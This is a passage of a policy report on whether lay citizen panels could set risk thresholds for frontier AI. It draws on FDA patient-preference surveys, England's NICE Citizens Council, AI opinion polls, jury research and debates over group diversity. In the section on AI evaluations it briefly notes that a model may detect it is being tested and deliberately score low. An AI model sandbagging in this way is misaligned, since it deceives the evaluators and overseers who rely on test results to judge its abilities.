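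The researchers inferred the acceptable risk of death from people's choices, using a method called a discrete-choice experiment, so nobody had to name a figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's choices imply that losing a tenth of their weight is worth two points, and that each additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death subtracts one point. That person should accept a device that achieves this weight loss as long as the risk of death is below 2 in 10,000. In general, the maximum acceptable risk is *B*/*c*, where *B* is the value of the benefit and *c* is the value lost per unit of risk.

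People differed a good deal, so the researchers built a tool that could report results separately for more cautious and more risk-tolerant patients. In one example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years.

The FDA soon used the results. In January 2015 it approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 patients, those with an active implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's main target of ten. The FDA approved the device anyway, partly on the basis of the survey, which it cited as evidence that some patients would accept the risks for that much weight loss. In 2016 the agency published guidance on how other manufacturers could submit evidence about patients'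 preferences.

The FDA could rely on the preferences of more risk-tolerant patients when approving a device, because more cautious patients could decline the operation. People can't opt out of the risk that a stranger will use an AI model to make a weapon, so a limit that suits the most tolerant tenth of the population would expose everyone else to more danger than they accept. Someone has to decide whether the limit should follow the average person, the majority or the more cautious members of the public. A survey cannot settle that, but a panel at least lets people with different tolerances argue about it.

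AI also spreads its benefits and harms unevenly. The patients in the FDA study would have received both the weight loss and the risk. A person with an incurable disease may gain a great deal from faster medical research, while a healthy person in a country with little access to AI may gain almost nothing and face a similar chance of dying in a pandemic. The discrete-choice method could work for AI, but the organisers would need to publish results for different groups, not just an average.

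### The NICE Citizens Council

England's main experiment with lay judgment about health spending was the Citizens Council, a standing panel of 30 members of the public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, set it up in 2002. A recruitment firm picked the members from several thousand applicants to reflect the population, so they were more varied than the usual participants in consultations, but they had volunteered. They met for two or three days at a time, heard from witnesses and wrote a report on one question.

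NICE kept the calculations for its expert committees and asked the Council about the values behind them. For example, NICE asked whether it should treat a year of life as worth more to a young person than to an old one. The Council thought that it should not, but that committees could consider age where it affected how well a treatment worked. NICE included this view in *Social Value Judgements*, the principles it wrote for its committees in 2005 and revised in 2008.

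NICE did not always agree with the Council. A majority of members wanted NICE to make exceptions for people in immediate danger of dying (the "rule of rescue"), even if the treatment was poor value by the usual measure. NICE refused, because the money would have to come from other patients, whom nobody could identify. In 2008, the Council also supported giving extra weight to severe illness. NICE introduced an explicit weight for severity only in 2022, after the Council had gone, so it is hard to say how much the members influenced it.

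For many years NICE generally considered a treatment good value if it cost less than £20,000 for each additional year of life in full health, and it needed increasingly strong reasons to recommend one that cost more than £30,000. Officials, not the Council, had set these figures. In 2008 NICE asked the Council when committees should depart from them, and members suggested circumstances such as a very severe illness. The Council therefore helped decide how to apply a threshold, which is a more modest role than setting one.

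The Council's last report followed a 2015 meeting on the use of data from patients' records. NICE later moved to NICE Listens, a programme that recruits new participants for each topic. Permanent members gain experience, but they may grow used to the organisation's way of thinking. The institution also has to keep finding suitable questions for them. An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by convening a new panel whenever it reviewed its risk tolerance.

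### What polls on the pace of AI measure

AI companies have rarely used any of these methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators on acceptable risk, because there was no evidence that it had consulted either. Pollsters have asked the public about AI many times, but usually not about how much risk is acceptable.

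*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, by The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov, and Fox News.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
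| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% |

All five polls found a majority for caution, and most of the difference between their results probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac and CBS News both asked in September what companies should do, and 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted them to stop, compared with 12% of CBS News's. Quinnipiac's question offered a pause "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and has an obvious purpose, while the CBS News question gave no reason or end date. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report*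 (2026) tested different wordings in a survey of 1,007 likely voters and also found that a majority preferred safety measures to either a ban or a hands-off approach.

Opinion also differs by party. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the CBS News poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. A panel that did not match the public's political mix could therefore reach a different answer from one that did, even on a question this general.

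A majority for slowing down AI doesn't show how much risk people would accept. Suppose people say AI is moving too fast whenever the risk they perceive, *p*, is greater than the risk they tolerate, *t*. One person may think there is a 20% chance of disaster and tolerate 10%. Another may think the chance is 1 in 1,000 and tolerate 1 in a million. Both will say AI is moving too fast, but the first tolerates 100,000 times as much risk as the second. The poll shows only that *p* is greater than *t*, which isn't enough to set a threshold because a threshold depends on the value of *t*.

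Pollsters would also need to know *p*, and people disagree widely about it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll from September in which about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw very little risk or none. People who want AI to slow down may also be worried about their jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

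People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without giving anything up. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of that 27% may have felt that nothing could be done, and others may not have meant their answer very seriously. A question that makes people give something up is a better test of how much risk they accept.

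### What chance of catastrophe would people accept?

An Australian survey came closer to asking about the level of risk. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending people's lives by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

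The first two answers are hard to reconcile. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, which is 300,000 times smaller than 1%. A single flight is not really comparable to the whole future of AI, but that difference can't fully explain so large a gap. Respondents probably took "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe", and many may have been willing to relax that standard when the question included something valuable in return.

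Noetel's own comparison depends on a value judgment. He calculates from experts' estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. That would be 600,000 deaths a year, or about five full airliners crashing every day. But the experts were predicting a small chance of one enormous disaster, and the 600,000 deaths are an average across futures with and without it. Someone who thinks one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents would say the comparison understates how bad the risk is.

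The question about delay is the most useful for setting a threshold, because respondents had to weigh a lower risk against a downside, as the patients in the FDA study did. Noetel says that even a 50-year delay had majority support. If that delay came with the same reduction in risk, most respondents were willing to wait about 11 years for each percentage point. That is a long time to wait, though people may underestimate what they would lose, such as medical treatments that arrive too late for them or their parents.

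Respondents only compared a risk of 0.5% with one of 5%, so their answer doesn't show that the public accepts 0.5%, or whether people would wait another ten years to reach 0.05%. Researchers could find out by varying the delay, the benefits and the risk across many questions until people were no longer willing to wait. A lay panel could then look at the results, ask why its members disagreed, and recommend a level knowing what people would have to give up to reach it.

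## How well do lay panels understand technical evidence?

Lay people can learn the basic facts of an unfamiliar technical subject in a few days and draw simple conclusions from them. They have more trouble with statistics and with disputes between experts over whether a method is sound. These difficulties matter for AI thresholds because most capability evaluations are fairly easy to describe but hard to interpret.

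### What panel members learn

At the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008, 74 Americans considered technologies, such as brain implants, that might one day enhance human abilities. Participants at six universities read a 61-page briefing and met for a weekend. They then questioned experts and each other in nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write recommendations (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*).

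Participants' average score on a six-question factual quiz rose from 4 before the first meeting to 5.3 at the end. The organisers also asked participants whether they were certain of each answer or guessing. On a scale from −6 to 12 that gave extra credit for being both correct and certain, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0. Participants had probably guessed many of their first answers, so the rise in the quiz score understates how much they learned.

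Participants learned more but still disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The share with no opinion fell from 55% to 3%. The share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%, and the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%.

Hamlett and colleagues tested only the participants, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were also unusually well educated. They were recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of Americans. Cobb (2011), who oversaw the data analysis, notes that the American public knew little about nanotechnology or human enhancement. A more representative panel might have started with less knowledge and needed more time.

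In a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy, 962 Americans discussed the subject online in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires, according to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025). Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. For example, Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants, and most Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases. CA FWD, a Californian partner in the project, reports in *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges* that the control group's opinions changed little, so news coverage during those weeks can't explain the difference.

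People who move against their own party's usual position have probably taken in some unfamiliar arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links changes of opinion in deliberation to well-reasoned arguments. But a person can change an opinion without understanding the evidence any better. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, draws on hundreds of deliberative polls to argue that deliberation makes people better informed and better at weighing trade-offs. Siu helps run the Stanford centre that organises these polls. The Forum's scores support the claim about information, but a factual quiz does not test how well people weigh trade-offs or judge which of two conflicting studies is more reliable.

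The effects may also fade. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from Stanford's CDDRL, describes a 2019 American poll whose participants' policy opinions had mostly returned to where they started by late 2020. Knowledge may last longer than opinions, but a panel that reconvened after a year to review a threshold would probably need a new briefing.

### What Oregon's panels teach other voters

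The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009, tests whether a panel can explain an issue to people who were not there. A roughly random group of voters spends four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. They hear from supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents. The experiments randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement, the official voter guide, or nothing. All voters then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false and said how confident they were. A confident correct answer scored 2, "don't know" scored 0, and a confident wrong answer scored −2. Voters who read the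 statement scored modestly higher.

The result is indirect evidence that the panels got their facts right. If a statement had been wrong on the points in the quiz, reading it should have lowered people's scores, as long as the researchers checked the answers independently of the panel. The quiz would not detect whether the panel had left out something important. Most ballot measures are also easier to check than a forecast about AI.

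Reading the statement helped most groups about equally. Racial and ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets gained slightly less, and neither distrust of deliberation nor prior knowledge of the issue explained the difference. Earlier research on the same reviews found that voters with less accurate beliefs gained more.

### How jurors handle DNA evidence

Experiments with jurors are a harder test, because jurors have to use the evidence as well as remember it. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) showed a filmed trial to 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty, and who formed 60 juries of eight. Their earlier version of the study, *Science in the Jury Box* (2007), gives fuller results.

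In the trial, the police found two hairs in a bank robber's discarded sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers and share it with relatives on that side, so it can narrow the list of suspects but cannot identify one person. Most participants had never heard of mitochondrial DNA.

Jurors learned the main points of the DNA evidence well. Before deliberating, 89% knew that ordinary DNA from the cell nucleus is better at identifying someone than mitochondrial DNA. The researchers had also planted a false lead, a half-brother who had the same father as the defendant but a different mother. No lawyer or expert mentioned that having a different mother ruled him out as the source of the hairs, but 90% of jurors worked it out.

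The jurors did less well on a dispute between the two experts. Some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA, so the FBI did not rule a man out if his DNA differed from the hairs at only one position. Yet its expert counted only exact matches when he testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match. The defence expert pointed out that the test would fail to exclude more men than that. The prosecutor replied that this was irrelevant because the defendant had shown only one version. He was wrong, because the estimate was about how many other men the test could not exclude. About two thirds of jurors gave the right answer on a questionnaire, but recordings of the deliberations show several accepting the prosecutor's argument.

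Jurors' average score on eight factual questions rose only from 5.6 before deliberation to 5.8 afterwards, so they learned most of what they knew from the trial itself. Education and courses in science and mathematics affected scores more than deliberation did, and jurors with more reservations about science scored lower. Hans (2025) notes in *Juries Judging Science*, a review of the research, that less educated jurors gained most from deliberating.

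Jurors who understood the science better were also more convinced that the defendant was the robber. Those who wrote nothing correct when asked to define mitochondrial DNA put the chance at 55% on average, while those who made two or more correct statements put it at 74%. Better-educated jurors may just trust prosecutors more, but the gap raises the worry that a panel's view of a threshold could depend on which members understood the briefing.

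Real juries seem to handle technical evidence better than its difficulty would suggest. Hans reports that judges agreed with the jury in 78% of both criminal and civil trials in one large study, and that disagreement is about as common in simple cases as in complex ones. Few judges have a scientific background, though, so this shows that juries do about as well as another group of non-specialists. In a study of 50 Arizona juries, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about the experts' credentials or experience, and a third were about causation.

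The Arizona jurors with the best understanding of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to be the most influential. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who can do this. About one in six of the Delaware participants had moderate or substantial work experience in science or mathematics. At that rate, about three quarters of randomly drawn groups of eight, and almost all groups of 30, would include at least one person with such experience.

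When juries go wrong, it is often because nobody told them something they needed to know. In an asbestos trial that Hans describes, the jury awarded every plaintiff damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies a good deal from person to person, but the defence had called no witness to explain this. A panel on AI would have the same difficulty if no one told it that a model had been tested without its most useful tools.

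### Can a diverse group beat the experts?

Some political theorists argue that variety in a group can make up for its members' lack of expertise. Much of the support for this argument comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated simple search procedures looking for the highest value on a list of 2,000 points. A team of ten procedures picked at random did better than a team of the ten that performed best individually. They also proved a theorem meant to explain why.

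The theorem has several assumptions, some of which its critics had to spell out:

- Everyone ranks the possible answers in the same order, and one answer is best.
- Each person either improves an answer or leaves it alone, and never makes it worse.
- Nobody can always find the best answer alone.
- Whenever the group has an answer that is not the best, at least one person can improve it.
- One person is better on average than anyone else, and a team of identical copies of that person does no better than one copy.

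Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four possible answers and three people.

| Current answer | Its value | Person 1 changes it to | Person 2 changes it to | Person 3 changes it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Person 1 does best alone, reaching an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with about 0.69 for the others. But Person 1 gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of Person 1. A team of Persons 1 and 2 always reaches D. Starting from A, for example, Person 1 moves to B, Person 2 moves to C, and Person 1 moves to D.

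The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this result to argue that inclusive deliberation, combined with majority rule, makes democracy more likely to find the right answer than "any variant of the rule of the few". She thinks deliberation should include as many ways of thinking as possible, because nobody knows in advance which problems a society will face. Where a group has to be small, she favours choosing its members at random.

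The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face of a die, and unlimited copies of each. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver. The first team does better, but only because the theorem assumes that all six together always succeed and that copies add nothing to each other. Human experts are not copies, so ten engineers can divide up a problem or notice each other's mistakes.

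Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, which suggests that randomness had helped more than diversity. Other researchers have defended the simulation, but *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* uses a different model, in which adding more people who think alike brings diminishing returns. It finds that sortition uses diversity better than elections or expert rule do, but that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation beats every alternative.

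The theorem cannot apply to whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that question has only two answers. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other in such cases. The theorem assumes that nobody can always find the right answer alone, and that nobody ever changes a right answer to a wrong one. With only two options, it follows that anyone who starts with the wrong answer must keep it. But the theorem also assumes that someone can improve on a wrong answer.

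Estimating the probability of a rare AI harm has more than two possible answers, but it violates a different assumption, that everyone can recognize a better answer. In the example, everyone can see that C is better than B. If one panel member says that 20 people a year will try to cause a disaster and another says 200, nobody can check which is closer, so the group can't tell whether its estimate is improving. The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the answers in the same way, but members of the public disagree about values. This assumption is least realistic when a panel sets the acceptable level of risk, which is the part of a threshold where lay people have the strongest claim to a say.

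If a panel averaged its members' guesses, nobody would need to recognise a better answer, but averaging works only if the errors cancel out. Suppose the true number of attempts is 20. Guesses of 10 and 30 average to 20, but guesses of 10 and 70, which are further apart, average to 40, twice the true number. Panel members who read the same briefing will also tend to make errors in the same direction, and adding more members would not correct them.

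The theory is more useful for listing possible harms. A nurse or a locksmith may think of a way to misuse a model that specialists have missed, and the specialists can usually recognise a good suggestion. These conditions are close to the theorem's assumptions, and a panel could list harms without estimating probabilities.

### What a panel would need to know about an AI evaluation

A panel advising on capability thresholds would need to understand at least four things about how evaluators test models. The research on juries and panels suggests that members could learn the basic point of each, but not all of the detail.

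| What members need to understand | Closest evidence | What they could learn in a few weekends |
|---|---|---|
| What a benchmark measures | 89% of jurors knew which kind of DNA identifies people better | What a score does and doesn't show |
| Why a model may underperform | 90% of jurors ruled out the half-brother, but many struggled with the experts' dispute | That a low score isn't proof of safety, but not how far it is out |
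| How evaluators measure uplift | 60% of American adults can identify the value of a control group | Why there are two groups, and the statistics with help |
| How uncertain forecasts are | Skilled forecasters and AI specialists have underestimated progress | How wide the range is, but not how to make a better forecast |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. If a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about viruses, it is good at answering that kind of question, but it may not be able to help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. The score may also be too high if similar questions were in the model's training data. These points are no harder to understand than the difference between the two kinds of DNA, which most of the Delaware jurors understood after watching one filmed trial.

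A model may score below its real ability because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or no access to tools. It may also refuse to answer because of its safety training, or detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, which is about as difficult to understand as why the half-brother could be eliminated. Judging how much a test has missed is more like resolving the dispute between the DNA experts, in which a confident but mistaken argument persuaded some jurors. Panel members would do better to ask the evaluators for a range and an independent specialist whether it is wide enough.

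An uplift trial compares a group using a model with a group working without one. The design is simple, but the results are easy to misread. Hans describes a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. If 1% of people chosen at random would match the DNA from a crime scene, many people conclude, without considering the other evidence, that a defendant who matches is 99% likely to be guilty.

The same mistake is possible with the trial of 50 novices in each group described earlier, which had a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model and about a 40% chance of catching one that doubled their success. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The evaluators would flag about 40 of the 100 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model would be dangerous about 47% of the time, not the 95% that the 5% false-alarm rate might suggest. Of the 915 models that passed, 60 would be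 dangerous, so passing the trial would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to about 7%. Lay people can probably follow this calculation when someone sets it out in numbers of models, but few would think of doing it themselves.

Jurors sometimes give technical evidence too little weight, though critics fear they will give it too much. A companion article on the Delaware trial, also called *Science in the Jury Box*, examined how jurors treated the prosecution's claim that the DNA test excluded 99.98% of the population. Some fell for well-known fallacies, but the figure did not overwhelm them, and their mistakes favoured the defence more often than the prosecution. A panel might similarly give too little weight to a sound AI evaluation. In an experiment that Hans reviews, mock jurors could tell good research from bad, but hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of both.

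Good materials help lay people understand technical evidence. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) found that jurors who took notes and received a notebook understood the evidence better than those who only took notes. The notebook contained the experts' slides, a checklist, a glossary and a list of witnesses. Organisers of an AI panel could also copy the half-brother test by giving members an invented evaluation with a flaw and seeing whether they notice it. This would be a better test of whether members were ready to advise on a threshold than a quiz on definitions.

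Members would also need to know how unreliable forecasts of AI progress have been. Many AI specialists have underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks, and so have superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields. In July 2025, for example, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sooner than many forecasters had expected.

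This record weakens the argument for leaving forecasts entirely to specialists, but it isn't evidence that lay people would forecast better. A panel therefore has no good reason to replace the experts' forecasts with its own. It could instead ask which safeguards should be ready if a dangerous ability arrives in six months, and which could wait if it takes three years.

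## How far do experts and briefing material steer a panel?

Experts and organisers can steer a panel a good deal, mostly before its members start talking, because they choose the question, the witnesses and the reading. Discussion weakens the effect of a slanted message, but only if some members have heard a different one. Panels on AI are easier to steer than most, because members arrive knowing little and many of the experts depend on AI companies for a salary or for access to models.

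### The question and the options

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from three citizens' juries on wind farms, which researchers ran in Scottish towns in the winter of 2013–14. The juries had 47 members in total, and each met on two Saturdays. The researchers recorded the discussions and later interviewed the witnesses.

An oversight board wrote the juries' question, which asked them to name and justify the main principles for decisions about wind farms. Members who opposed all wind farms could say so, and a few did. But a jury that wanted to reject wind farms everywhere had to go against its instructions.

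A question about AI could assume even more. A commissioner who asks which safeguards a company needs before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon has already assumed that release is acceptable with the right ones. If the commissioner instead asks whether anyone should release such a model, the panel can propose a red line. The Cambridge board's instructions were about accidents, and deliberate misuse hardly came up.

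Members can correct some of this if they control part of the agenda. The Scottish jurors chose their own themes for the second day, including local control and alternatives to wind power. But they chose them after a full day of testimony, so the witnesses had already influenced what they thought worth discussing.

### Who testifies

A panel's list of witnesses depends partly on who is available. The Scottish organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the oversight board, because nobody else was available. They also invited several women, but none could attend. Organisers of a project on electricity approached 34 people to find seven. Outsiders can rarely check how organisers chose the witnesses. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account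 of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee them.

Each Scottish jury heard one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. All three people who spoke in favour across the juries worked for renewable energy companies or trade bodies. Jurors found the neutral witness helpful but doubted his neutrality, and one complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". He may have had more influence than any of the advocates, because he spoke first, explained the basic terms and, unlike them, faced no opponent.

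In interviews, the witnesses defended their own evidence and criticised that of other witnesses. Four of the seven doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available. The organisers had asked most of the witnesses to raise issues and perspectives, but at least three thought their job was to educate the jurors. Few gave jurors any references. Witnesses also worried that presenting bad evidence had no consequences for the person who presented it.

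A neutral introduction to AI risk would be harder still. In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute project, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger argued for weeks. The typical worried participant still ended up putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. A witness who wanted to report the middle of that range could give the ordinary average, about 10%, or the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1.5%. Both are defensible, but a panel that heard 10% would probably set a much stricter limit than one that heard 1.5%.

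Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Others, such as evaluators at METR and Apollo Research, need a company's permission to see a model before release. Some critics of the companies rely on donors who want them to work on catastrophic risk. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a panel without most of the people who have seen the evidence, so it is more practical to make witnesses disclose their funding and have someone with different interests question them.

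### How information changes opinions

Research on juries suggests that the information members receive influences their opinions more than any other part of the process. Studies that Lindell reviews suggest that people who know less change their opinions more. People who start with little knowledge have the most to learn, so neither finding proves manipulation. But the findings mean that a mistake or slant in the briefing would do more damage on an unfamiliar subject such as capability testing than on taxes or schools.

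Jurors question some expert evidence more closely than the rest. When the Scottish jurors discussed health and the environment, they often deferred to science and asked for "clear" or unbiased facts, without discussing how they would recognise such facts. They were more critical about money. One group wanted to know how much the land and each part of a wind farm cost, and suggested an itemised bill that residents could compare with their savings on electricity. Another group pointed out that evidence about today's turbines might be out of date in 25 years, citing how computers had changed. A few jurors rejected expert evidence outright because it conflicted with what they already thought.

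The difference probably arises because everyone has experience of bills and gadgets, while few people can check a claim about the health effects of turbines. Most evidence on AI capabilities is also hard for lay people to check. Members might question a company closely about the cost of a safeguard but accept its test results with little argument.

Discussion can protect people from a slanted message if they talk with others who have read a different one. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson gave participants an article about campaign finance reform in the United States. One version presented the issue as a matter of free speech, which tends to lower support for limits on donations, and the other as a matter of special interests, which tends to raise it. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. Discussion eliminated the article's effect in groups that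 included readers of both versions, but did not reduce it in groups where everyone had read the same one. The framing effects in the study also tended to be short-lived.

A lay panel whose members all read the same briefing resembles the groups that shared an article. Members chosen by lottery bring different opinions, which helps on a subject such as abortion, where most people have already heard arguments from both sides. Few people have heard both sides of the debate over whether a particular test underestimates a model's abilities, so on such points their different opinions may give little protection against being steered by the briefing.

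People's concerns about AI also respond to what they have just read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them more throughout. A briefing that describes biological weapons in detail and mentions cyberattacks in a sentence could therefore unintentionally lead to a stricter limit for biological weapons. However, the participants only read headlines and did not discuss them or hear a reply.

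### Do groups talk themselves into extremes?

Discussion among panel members can also distort their judgment, even without expert influence. Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment in which French citizens who liked their president and distrusted American foreign aid discussed both subjects. Afterwards they liked the president more and distrusted the United States more. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for what they already believe, and they may shift further to fit in.

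In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They split them into ten groups, each from a single city, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After the discussions, the groups held more extreme versions of the views they started with, liberal or conservative, and the views within each group were more alike.

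Deliberative polls have produced quite different results. Researchers closely involved with the method examined 21 polls, in which 372 small groups discussed a range of issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. The table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Possible distortion | How often it happened | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions became more alike | 60% of cases | Spread (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 |
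| The group moved towards the nearer extreme | 45% | Moved 0.22 towards the middle |
| The group moved towards the opinions of its men, or its better-educated or richer members | 45–49% | Between 0.15 away and 0.08 towards |

These changes are tiny compared with how much people changed their minds. The average opinion on an issue moved by 0.9 points, and the average individual moved by 2. Siu likewise argues that more skilled or higher-status participants don't have more influence when organisers structure the discussion to give everyone a fair chance.

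Both sets of results are probably right, because Sunstein's groups were like-minded while the polls mix people at random. The polls also discourage members from announcing their positions early and never ask them to agree. A consensus conference or citizens' jury has to write something together, so the pressure to agree is greater and the results from the polls may not apply. Organisers could check for this pressure by giving members a private questionnaire just before and after they approve the joint text. *Beyond Polarization* also warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss more complicated changes in who agrees with whom.

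The 21 polls provide little evidence about how far experts steer a panel. Suppose a briefing on AI exaggerates how well a safeguard works, and every group moves one point towards a laxer threshold. Groups that started on the lax side will move towards the extreme, while those that started on the strict side will move towards the middle. If men and women also move equally far, average polarisation and average domination could both be close to zero, even though the briefing misled everyone.

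### When an AI company runs the panel

The commissioner's influence over the question and the briefing is a particular concern when the commissioner is an AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all experimented with public input. In a speech that DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises, the organisation's Claudia Chwalisz made three criticisms of these exercises:

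- The companies keep control of the agenda, and important questions are often off the table.
- The results are only advisory.
- The process often falls short of accepted standards, for example because it takes place only online, uses a narrow sample, screens out people who know nothing about AI, or has no clear effect.

She asked whether a process could count as democratic oversight if the organisation it was meant to govern had commissioned it, or whether it was a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

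The problems with the process are the easiest to fix, since a company can hire an independent organiser and recruit a better sample. The panel's advisory status is a fair criticism, but it also applies to most panels that governments commission. The company's control of the agenda is a more serious problem for capability thresholds. A company can learn a lot by asking the public how a chatbot should behave, but it has less reason to ask whether it should delay a profitable model, so even a representative, well-briefed and fairly run panel might never be asked that question.

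Chwalisz calls the exercises important building blocks that broaden participation and set precedents, though not the final form of democratic governance. They let organisers practise explaining AI to lay people and give companies some experience of receiving recommendations. They can also produce useful data. Other researchers, for example, reused the results of a forum that Meta commissioned from Stanford in 2023. These benefits do not make a company suitable to commission a panel on its own thresholds. A public body could hire the same organisers and write the question itself.

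### Facilitators, note-takers and AI summaries

After the testimony, a panel has to turn hours of discussion into a page of recommendations, and a careless facilitator or organiser could change the result. In Scotland, each juror wrote suggestions on cards, and the jurors grouped the cards on a wall with occasional help from facilitators. Each jury then split into two groups to draft principles. The whole jury combined the drafts, rewording or simplifying them where necessary, and voted. Two of the organisers were available to correct misunderstandings by referring to the handbook or the witnesses' presentations. The researchers judged the facilitation unbiased, but their own team had run the project.

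Organisers increasingly use AI for some of this work. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026) says transcription and translation do almost no harm to deliberation, but objects to letting AI make sense of the discussion for members. One facilitator it quotes calls grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others noticed the energy in the room drop when AI took this over. The paper favours the approach taken by an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of each day, they received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had checked.

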